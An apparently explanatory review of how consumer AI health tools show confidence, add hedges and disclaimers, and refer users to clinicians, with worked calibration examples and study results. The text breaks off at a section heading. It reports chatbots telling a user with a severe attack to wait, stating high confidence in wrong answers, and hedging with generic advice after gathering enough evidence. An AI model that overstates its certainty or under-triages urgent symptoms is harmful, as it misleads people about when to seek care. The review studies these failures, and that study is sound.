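# Confidence displays, qualifiers and referral to human experts in consumer AI health tools

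## The three signals and what calibrated trust means

Consumer AI health tools are programs that answer the public's health questions with no clinician in between. Many now run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained to generate text, and they come in four main forms. General chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer health questions along with questions on other topics. Several chatbot companies have added dedicated health modes, where users can connect medical records or data from a watch. Symptom checkers are an older type, in which users answer a series of set questions and get a list of possible causes and a suggested level of care. AI search summaries appear above the links on a results page, and many people read them without having set out to use AI.

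Use of AI for health questions is already widespread. In a poll of US adults from February and March 2026, KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that 32% had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. In a second KFF (2026) poll, from May, monthly use was 29%, up from 17% two years earlier. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions.

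Most consumer use of AI for health happens outside the specialised products. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, by Raynes and Maese, describes a late 2025 Gallup survey in which general chatbots were the most common tool for health questions (61%), followed by AI search summaries (55%). Even people with early access to OpenAI's separate health space held more than 70% of their health conversations elsewhere in ChatGPT, and OpenAI has since let users draw on their connected records from any chat. Companies therefore need ways to show users how far to rely on an answer that work in an ordinary chat window, where people also ask about unrelated topics.

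### Three signals on one screen

In an invented case, an adult with asthma wakes at two in the morning, short of breath. She has used her reliever inhaler three times since midnight, and each dose has helped for less time than the one before. She asks a chatbot whether she can wait until her doctor's practice opens. She cannot safely wait, but the chatbot wrongly answers that this sounds like a mild flare-up and that she should rest upright and ring the practice at eight.

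Her situation is ordinary. Seven in ten health conversations in ChatGPT take place outside normal clinic hours, according to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026). A Pew Research Center survey from June 2026 found that 15% of US adults use chatbots to help decide whether to go to a doctor (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, 2026).

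Three kinds of signal could make her reconsider. One is a confidence display, such as a line beside the answer that reads "Confidence: 55%", an amber bar, or shading under the word "mild". It shows the system's confidence estimate, which is its own figure for how likely its answer is to be right. The display is only as reliable as that estimate. If about 55 of every 100 answers marked 55% are right, and the same holds at other levels, the system has good model calibration, which is a property of the software and not of the person reading the answer.

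The chatbot can also use a qualifier, which is wording that limits its answer. A qualifier is either a hedge or a disclaimer. A hedge is specific to the answer, as in "I can't tell how severe this attack is without knowing your oxygen level." A disclaimer is a notice that stays the same whatever the user asks, such as "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of the window. *About Copilot Health*, Microsoft's help page for its health mode, includes the disclaimer that the product "is not intended to diagnose or treat medical conditions".

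The last signal is escalation, which covers whether the tool directs a user to human care and what route it offers. On her screen this might be a red panel above the answer reading "Get emergency help now", with a button that dials the number. For less urgent cases, the route could be a nurse line or a list of clinicians. Fortune (2026) reported at Copilot Health's launch that it connects to directories users can search by specialty, location, language and insurance cover. This would help her find a lung specialist next week but not at two in the morning. In a full handoff, the tool would transfer her to a professional along with the information it had collected about her case.

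An interface that combines a confidence display, qualifiers and a route to a human expert has layered trust signals. A user who is frightened and short of oxygen still has to work out what to do after reading "Confidence: 55%" or "I can't tell how severe this is". The red panel referring her to a human expert gives her an action, which she can take without judging how good the chatbot is.

The panel appears, though, only if the system recognises the danger, and this is the same system that has just called her attack mild. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine found a similar problem in an early version of OpenAI's health mode. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes one asthma scenario in which the tool's explanation identified early warning signs of respiratory failure, yet its advice was to wait. This is under-triage, which means advising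 less urgent care than a case needs. OpenAI has since replaced the models. Its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports gains in recognising when someone may need urgent care, and lists "explaining uncertainty without overstating confidence" among the company's aims. The developers' aims therefore roughly match the purpose of the three signals. Whether users then act any differently is a separate question, and it depends on a distinction that everyday talk about "trusting AI" tends to blur.

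### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is an attitude towards a tool, while reliance is what a person does with its advice, such as accepting it, checking it or acting on it. The woman with asthma may distrust chatbots and still go back to bed because this one's answer was the only one she could get at that hour.

Survey data show that some people act on AI health information without strongly trusting it. Raynes and Maese report that among people who had used AI for health in the previous 30 days, a third trusted the information, a third distrusted it and the rest did neither. Only 4% trusted it strongly, yet 14% had skipped a visit to a provider because of what they read. Everyone who skipped a visit could have been among the third who trusted the information, but people without strong trust in it must account for at least 10 of the 14 percentage points.

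That 14% is not a count of mistakes, because some of those visits were probably unnecessary, and an AI answer that spared someone a pointless trip was helpful. Overreliance means accepting wrong advice and underreliance means rejecting correct advice, so judging either requires knowing whether the advice was right. Surveys of this kind do not collect that information.

Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the tool is for the question at hand. In *When the Chatbot Becomes the Doctor*, an essay for the MIT AgeLab, Yarza Navarro-Schär writes that trust becomes calibrated when the interaction gives users enough information to trust the system less where it falls short and more where it performs well. Someone who trusts a chatbot moderately on everything, from explaining a cholesterol result to judging an asthma attack, may trust it the right amount on average but too much or too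 little on nearly every question.

Lowering people's trust does not necessarily calibrate it. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 500 US adults. Some participants saw only the standard disclaimer that AI can make mistakes, while others first read cards describing specific risks of LLMs, with examples. Average trust was clearly lower among those who read the cards, at 2.73 on a five-point scale compared with 3.13 in the disclaimer group. But the cards did not make people more confident in deciding when to use an LLM for health. Their average confidence was 3.85, compared with 3.97 in the disclaimer group, and the difference was not significant. The experiment also does not show whether the lower trust was more accurate, because it did not test whether participants could tell good answers from bad.

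### How researchers measure trust and reliance

Trust is usually measured with questionnaires. Zhou and colleagues asked participants to rate their agreement with eleven statements. Some concern the tool's character, such as whether it is honest. Others concern intentions, such as "I would not hesitate to use the information they supplied me". The intention items come close to measuring reliance, but participants can agree with them without having acted on the information.

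Questionnaire results also depend heavily on wording. KFF's March poll found that 69% of people who had used AI for physical health trusted it "a great deal" or "a fair amount" to provide reliable health information, roughly double Gallup's figure for recent users. The difference more likely comes from Gallup's neutral middle answer, which a third of its respondents chose, than from a change in public opinion over a few months.

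Reliance is harder to measure. In laboratory studies, researchers usually show participants a set of answers already known to be right or wrong and record which ones the participants accept. In a common variant, participants first give their own answer, then see the AI's and may change their minds. Both methods measure the share of correct advice that people accept and the share of wrong advice that they accept. Researchers need both numbers because a fall in the acceptance of wrong advice could mean that people are judging advice better or that they are now rejecting all of it.

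The third thing to measure is whether users check what they read, and there is little evidence on this. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 online crowd workers, of whom 63 had used chatbots for health. Twelve of the 63 cross-checked what they read, and 30 followed the advice. Both rates were lower than for search engines and health websites. Many chatbot users seem to have neither verified the answer nor used it. The sample is small, and chatbots have changed a lot since the survey.

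In KFF's larger poll, 58% of those who used AI for physical health followed up with a doctor, though they weren't necessarily checking what the AI had told them. In the Gallup survey, 59% of recent users had used AI for research before seeing a doctor, and many of those appointments would presumably have happened anyway.

In November 2026, Apple launched a study of how people use conversational health AI, which may provide better data on ordinary use. It hopes to recruit 200,000 Americans (Landi, 2026, *HLTH26*). The study covers both what drives consumer trust and the quality of the AI's responses (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Apple, OpenEvidence launch conversational health AI study and app*). Detecting calibration requires data on both, because calibration is the relation between trust and response quality.

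### The acceptance gap

An invented example shows what to look for in the two acceptance rates. A chatbot gives a user 100 answers, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong. She accepts 72 of the right ones, or 90%, and 12 of the wrong ones, or 60%. The difference between the two rates is her acceptance gap:

acceptance gap = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted = 90% − 60% = 30 points

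Someone who accepts every answer or rejects every answer has a gap of zero. A person who could always tell good answers from bad would have a gap of 100 points.

Now the company adds a stern warning to every answer, and her rates of accepting good and bad answers both fall by 20 points. The warning would look like a success in a study that counted only the bad answers she accepted. But the gap between the two rates is still 30 points, so she is more reluctant to accept any answer and no better at telling which ones to doubt. A signal that appeared mainly on bad answers, and lowered her acceptance of only those by 20 points, would widen the gap to 50 points.

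| | No warning | Warning on every answer | Signal that affects only wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 72 (90%) | 56 (70%) | 72 (90%) |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 12 (60%) | 8 (40%) | 8 (40%) |
| Acceptance gap | 30 points | 30 points | 50 points |
| Right answers rejected | 8 | 24 | 8 |

The blanket warning and the selective signal prevent the same four cases of overreliance, but the blanket warning also causes sixteen additional cases of underreliance, while the selective signal causes none. The gap is therefore a better test of a trust signal than the level of trust or the amount of reliance alone.

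### Why health is a hard case

The acceptance gap assumes that users have a basis for accepting or rejecting an answer. But Zhou and colleagues note that people looking for health information often lack the medical knowledge to verify what an LLM produces, so the practical decision may be whether to bring a question to it at all. That was one reason they measured people's confidence in their decisions instead of running an accept-or-reject test.

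In KFF's May poll, 44% of adults were not confident that they could tell true from false health information from a chatbot. Among those who use AI for health at least monthly, 69% were confident, compared with 51% of those who use it occasionally or never. Practice might explain the difference, but so might familiarity without any gain in skill. Either way, people learn little from experience here, because most minor complaints clear up whatever they do, so bad advice to wait will often seem good.

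The other difficulty is that the two kinds of error rarely do equal harm. If the woman with asthma accepts the wrong advice to rest until eight, she may die. If instead her attack had been mild and she had rejected sound advice to stay at home, she would have lost a night's sleep and perhaps faced a large bill. In the worked example, the blanket warning prevented four cases of overreliance but added sixteen of underreliance. That is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does, on average, more than four times the harm of rejecting a right one. The ratio could easily be far higher than four for breathlessness at night, but probably is not for help with the wording of a lab report. The gap shows how well a user tells right answers from wrong ones. Given that ability, how cautious she should be depends on the harm each error would do.

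Public attention goes mostly to overreliance. According to Yarza Navarro-Schär, a Florida pastor is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT repeatedly classed his symptoms as harmless and discouraged him from seeing a doctor, until he entered intensive care with a blood clot in the lungs. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) reports that the family of a Seattle woman with epilepsy, who died after tapering off her medication, filed a wrongful-death suit in October 2026 that also blames the chatbot's advice. These are allegations, but the harm they describe is easy to picture. Because people who ignore good advice have nobody to sue, underreliance leaves much less of a record.

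Too little reliance can also be dangerous, so more doubt is not always safer. Suppose the chatbot had got the asthma case right, and its answer had been to call an ambulance. A low confidence figure or a line about AI making mistakes could then persuade her to wait until morning.

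## How a tool estimates its own confidence

An LLM writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before writing each one, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Estimating confidence from these probabilities takes the least extra computation, because the model already produces them. A developer can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, generate several answers and see whether they agree, or have a separate program check the answer. These methods can give very different figures for the same answer, so the number a user sees depends partly on which method the developer chose.

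### Word probabilities

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, turned token probabilities into a figure for each word. They averaged the log probabilities of the tokens in a word, converted the average back into a probability and subtracted it from 1:

uncertainty of a word = 1 − exp(average log probability of its tokens)

Suppose a chatbot writes "bronchospasm", a tightening of the airways, in three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The average of their natural logarithms is −0.34, which converts back to a probability of 0.71, so the word's uncertainty is 1 − 0.71, or 0.29. Multiplying the three probabilities would make long words look more doubtful than short ones because they contain more tokens.

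The calculation takes almost no computing power, but it needs access to the model's probabilities, which some companies do not release. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) had to leave Claude and Gemini out of their tests for this reason in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*. A company that builds a health app on someone else's model may therefore be unable to use this method.

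Word probabilities also reflect uncertainty about phrasing as well as meaning, as *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) points out. A model that is about to advise rest might split its probability between "rest", "lie down" and "take it easy", so each phrase gets a low probability even though the advice is the same. Multiple-choice exam questions avoid this problem because the answer is a single letter. Word probabilities are therefore probably a better guide to confidence on those questions than they would be for a paragraph of chat advice.

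### Asking the model for a percentage

The simplest method is to let the model answer the question, then use a second prompt to make it rate that answer from 0 to 100. This adds only a few tokens and works with any chatbot.

However, the ratings cluster together. The nine models that Bentegeac and colleagues tested typically gave ratings between 90 and 100, usually in multiples of five, whether or not the answer was right. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in three newer open models on mathematics problems, where fewer than 5% of the ratings fell below 50%.

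In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models also stated higher confidence in answers presented as their own than in answers presented as the user's. A model's stated confidence can also differ sharply from its word probabilities. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave LLaMA-3-8B, a small open model, medical questions with the correct option removed. Its stated confidence averaged 97%, while the probability it assigned to the options it picked averaged 28%.

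### Sampling several answers

LLMs usually choose tokens with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. A developer can run the question ten times and measure how far the answers agree. The standard measure is semantic entropy, which groups the answers by meaning first. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, and a second language model usually makes that judgement. *HalluScan* (2026) gives the formula, where p is the share of answers in each group:

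semantic entropy = −Σ p × log p

Suppose the chatbot in the asthma case answers ten times. It advises waiting until morning seven times, calling an ambulance twice and ringing an out-of-hours line once. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.80. Dividing by the natural log of 10, the highest entropy possible with ten answers, gives 0.35 on a scale from 0 (all agree) to 1 (all differ). Different wordings of "wait" count as the same answer, which fixes the main fault of word probabilities.

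Researchers generally rate sampling well. *Calibrated?* (2026) uses it because earlier studies had found it the most consistently calibrated method on clinical questions. On questions about medical images, *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found that sampling was better calibrated than stated percentages in small models. It also found that no change in prompt wording reliably improved calibration.

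Generating ten answers, however, takes about ten times as much computing as generating one, and comparing them takes more. The method also misses any error that the model makes every time. If all ten answers to the woman with asthma had been to wait, the entropy would have been zero. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* reports this pattern in o1, DeepSeek-R1 and other earlier models, whose repeated answers agreed more often than their low accuracy justified.

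### Separate checkers and retrieved sources

A checker assesses an answer after the model has written it. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compares several checkers on medical questions. One asks the model whether its answer is correct, then divides the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Another, called a probe, is a small program trained to predict errors from the numbers inside the model as it processes the text. Running a probe takes little computation, but building one requires access to the model's internals and a set of answers known to be right or wrong.

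A second LLM can also act as a judge, which roughly doubles the cost. Judges have particular trouble with omissions. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) describes a chatbot answer that a clinician and an LLM judge both rated incomplete, but for different reasons. Comparing only their verdicts would count this as agreement. The clinician noticed that the answer lacked a warning about weights falling on the abdomen, while the judge flagged missing advice on when to seek help and on conditions such as pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy.

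When a tool searches for relevant pages and writes its answer from them, it can then check each claim against a source outside the model. But *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* notes that such answers can depart from the retrieved evidence while still sounding confident, so links alone do not show that the claims were checked. A match also shows only that the source contains the claim. The source may still be wrong for the user's situation, as when an accurate page on mild asthma is used to answer a question about a severe attack.

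### Calibration error

Whatever method produced the figures, the usual measure of model calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

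In a hypothetical test, a chatbot states 90% confidence on 100 answers, of which 70 are right, and 60% confidence on another 100, of which 50 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 20 and 10 percentage points. Each group holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.15.

A tool can easily achieve a low ECE with useless confidence scores. The chatbot got 120 of the 200 answers right, so it could put "60%" on every answer and have an ECE of zero. Wang and colleagues make the general point that constant confidence equal to overall accuracy is perfectly calibrated but cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. A user who saw 60% on every answer would have no reason to doubt one more than another, so her acceptance gap would not change.

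Two other measures assess how well confidence figures separate right answers from wrong ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence figure than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 if the figures don't separate the two at all and 1 if they separate them perfectly. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It depends on both calibration and separation, and a lower score is better.

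| Figures shown on the same 200 answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on one half, 60% on the other | 0.15 | 0.255 | 0.60 |
| Corrected to 70% and 50% | 0 | 0.230 | 0.60 |
| 60% on every answer | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |

ECE also depends on how researchers choose the groups, because overconfidence and underconfidence within a group cancel out. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the Brier score as its main measure partly for that reason.

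### Recalibration

The middle row of the table is an example of recalibration, which changes the confidence figure but not the answer. If 70% of past answers marked 90% were right, the tool shows 70% instead of 90%.

Where word probabilities are available, the common technique is temperature scaling. The model gives each option a score, and the software divides all the scores by one number, the temperature, before converting them into probabilities. If two options have scores 4 points apart, the higher-scoring one gets a probability of 98% without scaling. A temperature of 4 reduces the difference to 1 point and the probability to 73%. The options stay in the same order, so the answer doesn't change. Developers choose the temperature that best fits a set of questions with known answers.

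Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, tested temperature scaling on two small open models. Before scaling, Qwen2.5-7B was more than 99% confident in its answers to 69% of the English exam questions, but only 66% of those answers were correct. Scaling with a temperature of 8.7 cut its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.39 to 0.07. The model also made fewer errors when it was more confident, with an error rate of 10% on the fifth of questions where its first choice was furthest ahead of its second, compared with 44% overall.

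The other model, Jais, shows that a low ECE doesn't guarantee useful confidence figures. On Arabic questions, scaling cut its ECE from 0.31 to 0.04, lower than Qwen's in English. But its confidence was then nearly the same for every answer, with 98% of the figures in two narrow bands around 27% to 35%, and its AUROC was 0.58.

Better separation of right answers from wrong ones requires a better signal, which developers can try to train into the model. One approach rewards the model for right answers and subtracts a penalty for the squared gap between its stated confidence and the outcome. When Wang and colleagues trained a model this way on mathematics, ECE fell but AUROC did not improve. The model almost never stated low confidence, so it rarely had the chance to be rewarded for doing so. Training it first on examples covering the whole range of confidence improved both measures under all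 five reward methods the team tried.

Some medical evidence suggests that training helps. In *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, the best model without fine-tuning scored 6% at recognising uncertain diagnoses in hospital records, while the fine-tuned models scored between 59% and 66%. Any such correction applies only to the model it was fitted on, so a company that updates its chatbot every few months has to repeat the work.

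### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers instead of one, and the set is designed to contain the right answer at a chosen rate. Suppose a developer accepts a 10% error rate and has 99 past questions with known answers. For each question, the software calculates a score by subtracting the probability the model assigned to the right answer from 1, so a high score means the model assigned it a low probability. The software then sorts the scores and uses the 90th smallest as the cut-off, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90.

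If the cut-off is 0.85, the tool answers each new question by listing every option with a probability of at least 0.15 (15%). If the model gives 50% to an asthma attack, 30% to a chest infection, 16% to a clot in the lungs and 4% to a panic attack, the user sees the first three.

The method meets its coverage target even with a poor model, but it can do so by listing every option, which tells the user nothing about which one is right. Mariya found coverage within 0.6 percentage points of the target in all 24 set-ups. At the 90% target, however, Qwen's sets on English questions averaged 2.5 of the four options, and a quarter of them contained all four. For Jais in Arabic, two-thirds of the sets listed every option.

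The guarantee is also an average over all questions, so a tool could reach 90% overall while doing much worse on, say, children's medicine. It holds only if new questions resemble the ones used to set the cut-off. A frightened user's message does not much resemble an exam question, and it has no list of possible answers. These differences seem to be the biggest obstacle to using the basic method in medical chatbots.

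### What measurements on medical questions show

*Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful medical comparison. It tested six models on 2,000 questions from MedMCQA, a bank of Indian medical exam questions, with 100 from each of 20 specialties. Each model answered and then rated its confidence in that answer from 0 to 100.

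| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Accuracy was a poor guide to calibration. Gemini 2.5 ranked second on accuracy but fifth on expected calibration error (ECE). Calibration varied more by subject than by model. Average ECE ranged from 0.041 for skin conditions to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. Applying the same correction to every subject would therefore leave some poorly calibrated.

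Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the average gap between a tool's confidence and its accuracy, whether the confidence is too high or too low. A tool that displays 85% confidence and is right 95% of the time has an ECE of 0.10 because it is underconfident. It therefore does not follow that an ECE of 0.10 means at least one confidently wrong recommendation in ten, which is how Boie and colleagues interpret it.

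Tahermazandarani and colleagues counted confident errors directly, on 500 questions from the same bank. GPT-5 was right on 83% and stated 81% confidence on average, with an ECE of 0.04. GPT-4o was right on 78% and averaged 91% confidence. Wrong answers stated with at least 80% confidence made up 3.4% of all GPT-5's answers and 18% of GPT-4o's, which is about one in five of GPT-5's errors and more than four in five of GPT-4o's. This is a large improvement between two models from the same company, but since GPT-5's confidence averaged 81%, many of its right answers must also have been stated with less than 80% confidence.

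The result was worse when the researchers replaced the right option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose that option only 19% of the time, and GPT-4o 38%. GPT-5's average confidence fell only to 69%. The test is a little unfair, since the question may have contained enough information but lacked the right option. Even so, a calibrated model should have had low confidence in the remaining options.

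Older models were much worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Average confidence was 76.1% on right answers and 74.4% on wrong ones. The largest difference for any model was 5.4 points, and Qwen2-7B was slightly more confident when it was wrong. Bentegeac and colleagues found that, for models of that generation, word probabilities were a better guide to whether an answer was right than stated percentages. For GPT-4o, AUROC on US licensing questions was 0.87 with word probabilities and about 0.70 with stated confidence.

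All of these models have successors, whose confidence has been measured mostly outside medicine, with mixed results. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six companies, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on general question answering. In the harder condition, 72% of the wrong answers came with confidence of 80 or above. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were underconfident when identifying the author of a text, and fewer than 1 in 200 of their answers were confidently wrong. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stated an average confidence of 43% but was right 5% of the time.

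Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall with health among its six subjects, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined. Gemini 4 Argon has the best rate, with wrong answers to 4% of the questions it did not get right, a group that includes those it declined. Yet Argon was overconfident in the authorship test, where its stated confidence averaged 22% and it was right 15% of the time. Good performance on one kind of task evidently does not carry over to another. Newer models are not automatically better either, since ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a worse Brier score than Google's previous generation. A company that wants to show confidence beside health answers has to test its accuracy on the health questions its own users ask.

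### Confidence in an answer is not the chance of being safe

Even a perfectly calibrated confidence figure describes only how likely an answer is to be right, while a user with asthma needs to know how likely she is to come to harm if she follows it. Suppose a chatbot gives the answer "mild flare-up, rest until morning" with 95% confidence, and such answers are right 95 times in 100. If the other five people are having a life-threatening attack, telling all 100 to rest until morning is bad advice.

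The cause can also be uncertain when the right action is clear. A model that assigned similar probabilities to an asthma attack, a chest infection and a clot in the lungs would show low confidence in any one diagnosis, and its sampled answers would differ. But if all three call for urgent care that night, there is little doubt about what the user should do. Tools would do better to estimate confidence in the recommended action separately from confidence in the cause.

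An answer can also be correct but leave out something important. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* gives the example of an answer that describes a drug's benefits accurately but never mentions a dangerous interaction. High confidence could be justified for every sentence in that answer, despite the omission.

### Symptoms the user never mentioned

Suppose two women send the chatbot the same message about their asthma. One can speak in full sentences and the other can manage only a few words between breaths, which is a sign of a severe attack, but neither mentions her breathing. The chatbot can only give both the same confidence figure, since it has the same text. A well-calibrated model might lower that figure because short messages often leave things out, but it still could not tell which woman was in danger without asking.

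Sampling more answers does not help, since all of them start from the same message. Rewording the question does not help either, because, as *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) notes, it cannot supply a missing fact about the patient. Tahermazandarani and colleagues added warnings that clinical details might be missing, and GPT-5's average confidence went from 80.9% to 79.8% under the strongest warning. They treat this as a failure, but the warnings removed nothing from the questions and accuracy hardly changed, so a large fall in confidence would have made GPT-5's calibration worse. The experiment does show that a general warning in the prompt does not replace finding out what is missing.

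AI models have struggled to ask the right questions. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) examined 943 failed consultations by GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In 30% of them, the model never asked the few questions that human reviewers considered decisive. In another 40%, it hedged or gave generic advice about tests even after it had gathered enough evidence. *AIPatient Arena* (2026) likewise found that models from different families took incomplete histories and tended not to follow up on patients' unclear replies. Purpose-built systems can do better. *MedClarify* (2026) describes a system that lists candidate diagnoses and picks questions that would distinguish between them, and reports about 48% fewer diagnostic errors than a single answer on the same incomplete cases.

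Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, tested more recent models on 50 synthetic patients, revealing a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of each patient's details. The models could diagnose, ask for one more detail or pass the case to a clinician, without being told how much was hidden. In 137 of the 200 situations, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Qwen 3.8 27B did not all choose the same action. Gemini gave a diagnosis 92% of the time both when it had three-quarters of the details and when it had all of them. When Qwen had all the details, it still asked for more in half the cases.

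Yang and Wu also tested the quality of Qwen's questions by comparing the detail it asked for with one picked at random. Qwen went on to diagnose 68% of the time after getting the detail it asked for and 57% of the time after getting a random one, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. When it did diagnose, it was right 65% of the time with the requested detail and 67% with the random one. Getting the requested detail may have made Qwen more likely to diagnose, but it did not make its diagnoses more reliable.

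## Showing confidence with numbers, labels and highlighted text

A confidence estimate can affect a user's decision only if the tool shows it in a form she understands. The table shows the several forms designers can choose from, each applied to the wrong answer in the asthma case, that the woman has a mild flare-up and can rest until morning. In each example, the chatbot's confidence in that answer is a hypothetical 55%.

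| Form | What might appear on her screen |
|---|---|
| Percentage | "Confidence: 55%" |
| High/low label | "Low confidence", with a "Learn more" link |
| Bar | A bar with 45% of its length in red, marked "Uncertainty: 45%" |
| Coloured words | Red shading behind "mild", darker if the model was less sure of the word |
| Diagram of reasoning steps | A box for "Rest until morning", joined to boxes for and against it, each with its own figure |
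| Frequency | "About 55 in 100 answers like this are right" |
| Source label | The names or icons of the websites behind the answer |

A label such as "low" hides the difference between 55% and 30%, and the designer has to decide where "low" ends. Unlike a single figure, coloured words and diagrams show which part of an answer is doubtful. A source label gives no estimate of confidence, although many users treat it as a sign that the answer is reliable.

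A frequency such as "7 in 10 people with these symptoms have a mild attack" names the group it describes, while "Confidence: 70%" leaves unclear what the 70% is a share of. But a company would need data on people with the same symptoms to make the first statement, and a chatbot's confidence estimate is not enough. A company with good test data could truthfully write that about 7 in 10 answers with this rating are right, though users could easily mistake that for a statement about their own chances.

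### Which number formats people understand

Most research on number formats is about how to tell patients the chance of a disease or a side effect. Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker (2025), in *Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities*, checked an expert panel's recommendations against 1,119 findings from 316 papers. They found strong evidence for icon arrays, which are grids of small symbols with some coloured in, and for keeping the same denominator throughout. They found strong evidence against "1 in X" figures and words such as "rare", because both can make a probability seem larger. A tool that kept the same denominator would write "70 in 100" and "55 in 100", not "7 in 10" and "11 in 20".

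The choice between percentages and frequencies seems to matter less. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) describes one highly credible study in which readers of a drug information table identified percentages more easily than rates per 1,000. Of two weaker studies, one favoured rates and the other percentages. *Framing the numerical findings of Cochrane plain language summaries* reports two randomised trials in which the presentation of numbers did not affect how well consumers and biomedical students understood medical research summaries.

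Much of the good reputation of frequencies comes from problems that are harder than reading a single confidence figure. *The effectiveness and acceptability of evidence synthesis summary formats* cites a 2017 meta-analysis in which 24% of people reached the right solution with natural frequencies, compared with 4% with probabilities. Ancker and colleagues use the term "natural frequencies" only for problems that combine several probabilities, such as working out the chance of having a disease after a positive test. Reading one confidence figure requires no such calculation, so the meta-analysis gives little reason to prefer "70 in 100" to "70%".

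There is better evidence on two smaller choices, whether to show decimals and whether to add numbers to verbal labels. In a large study that Ancker and colleagues rate as highly credible, people remembered whole-number percentages best, and recall fell with each added decimal place. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested words, numbers and both together on 1,202 people. Numbers, with or without words, conveyed the intended probability better than words alone. They studied expert judgement in general, but the result favours "Low confidence (55%)" over "Low confidence" alone.

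This research has limited bearing on AI confidence. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a primer for people who write patient decision aids, treats the chance of an event and the uncertainty around that chance as separate problems, and the evidence is mostly about the first. Only 5 of the 218 findings in Ancker and colleagues' first review compare ways of representing uncertainty. In their second review, *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, the evidence that format changes how people perceive a probability is far stronger than the evidence that it changes what they do. Good formatting can help someone read "55%" correctly, but researchers would need to test separately whether it changes what she does.

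### Confidence scores before chatbots

The first such tests used classifiers, programs that sort each case into one of a fixed set of categories and give a probability for it. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) summarizes the main results. Zhang and colleagues found in 2020 that people shown confidence scores accepted more of the high-confidence recommendations than of the low-confidence ones, but made no better decisions. They struggled with the same cases as the AI, so when a low score led them to reject its advice, they had no better answer of their own. Rechkemmer and Yin found that stated confidence changed what people believed about an answer, but the accuracy they had seen had more effect on what they accepted.

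When an AI tool shows low confidence, clinicians can often rely on their own judgment instead. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2020 study by Tschandl and colleagues in which diagnosis was more accurate with confidence scores than with AI advice alone. Most consumers cannot diagnose themselves, so a low score can help them only if it leads them to a reliable source or a professional.

### A bar, a diagram and red words on medical questions

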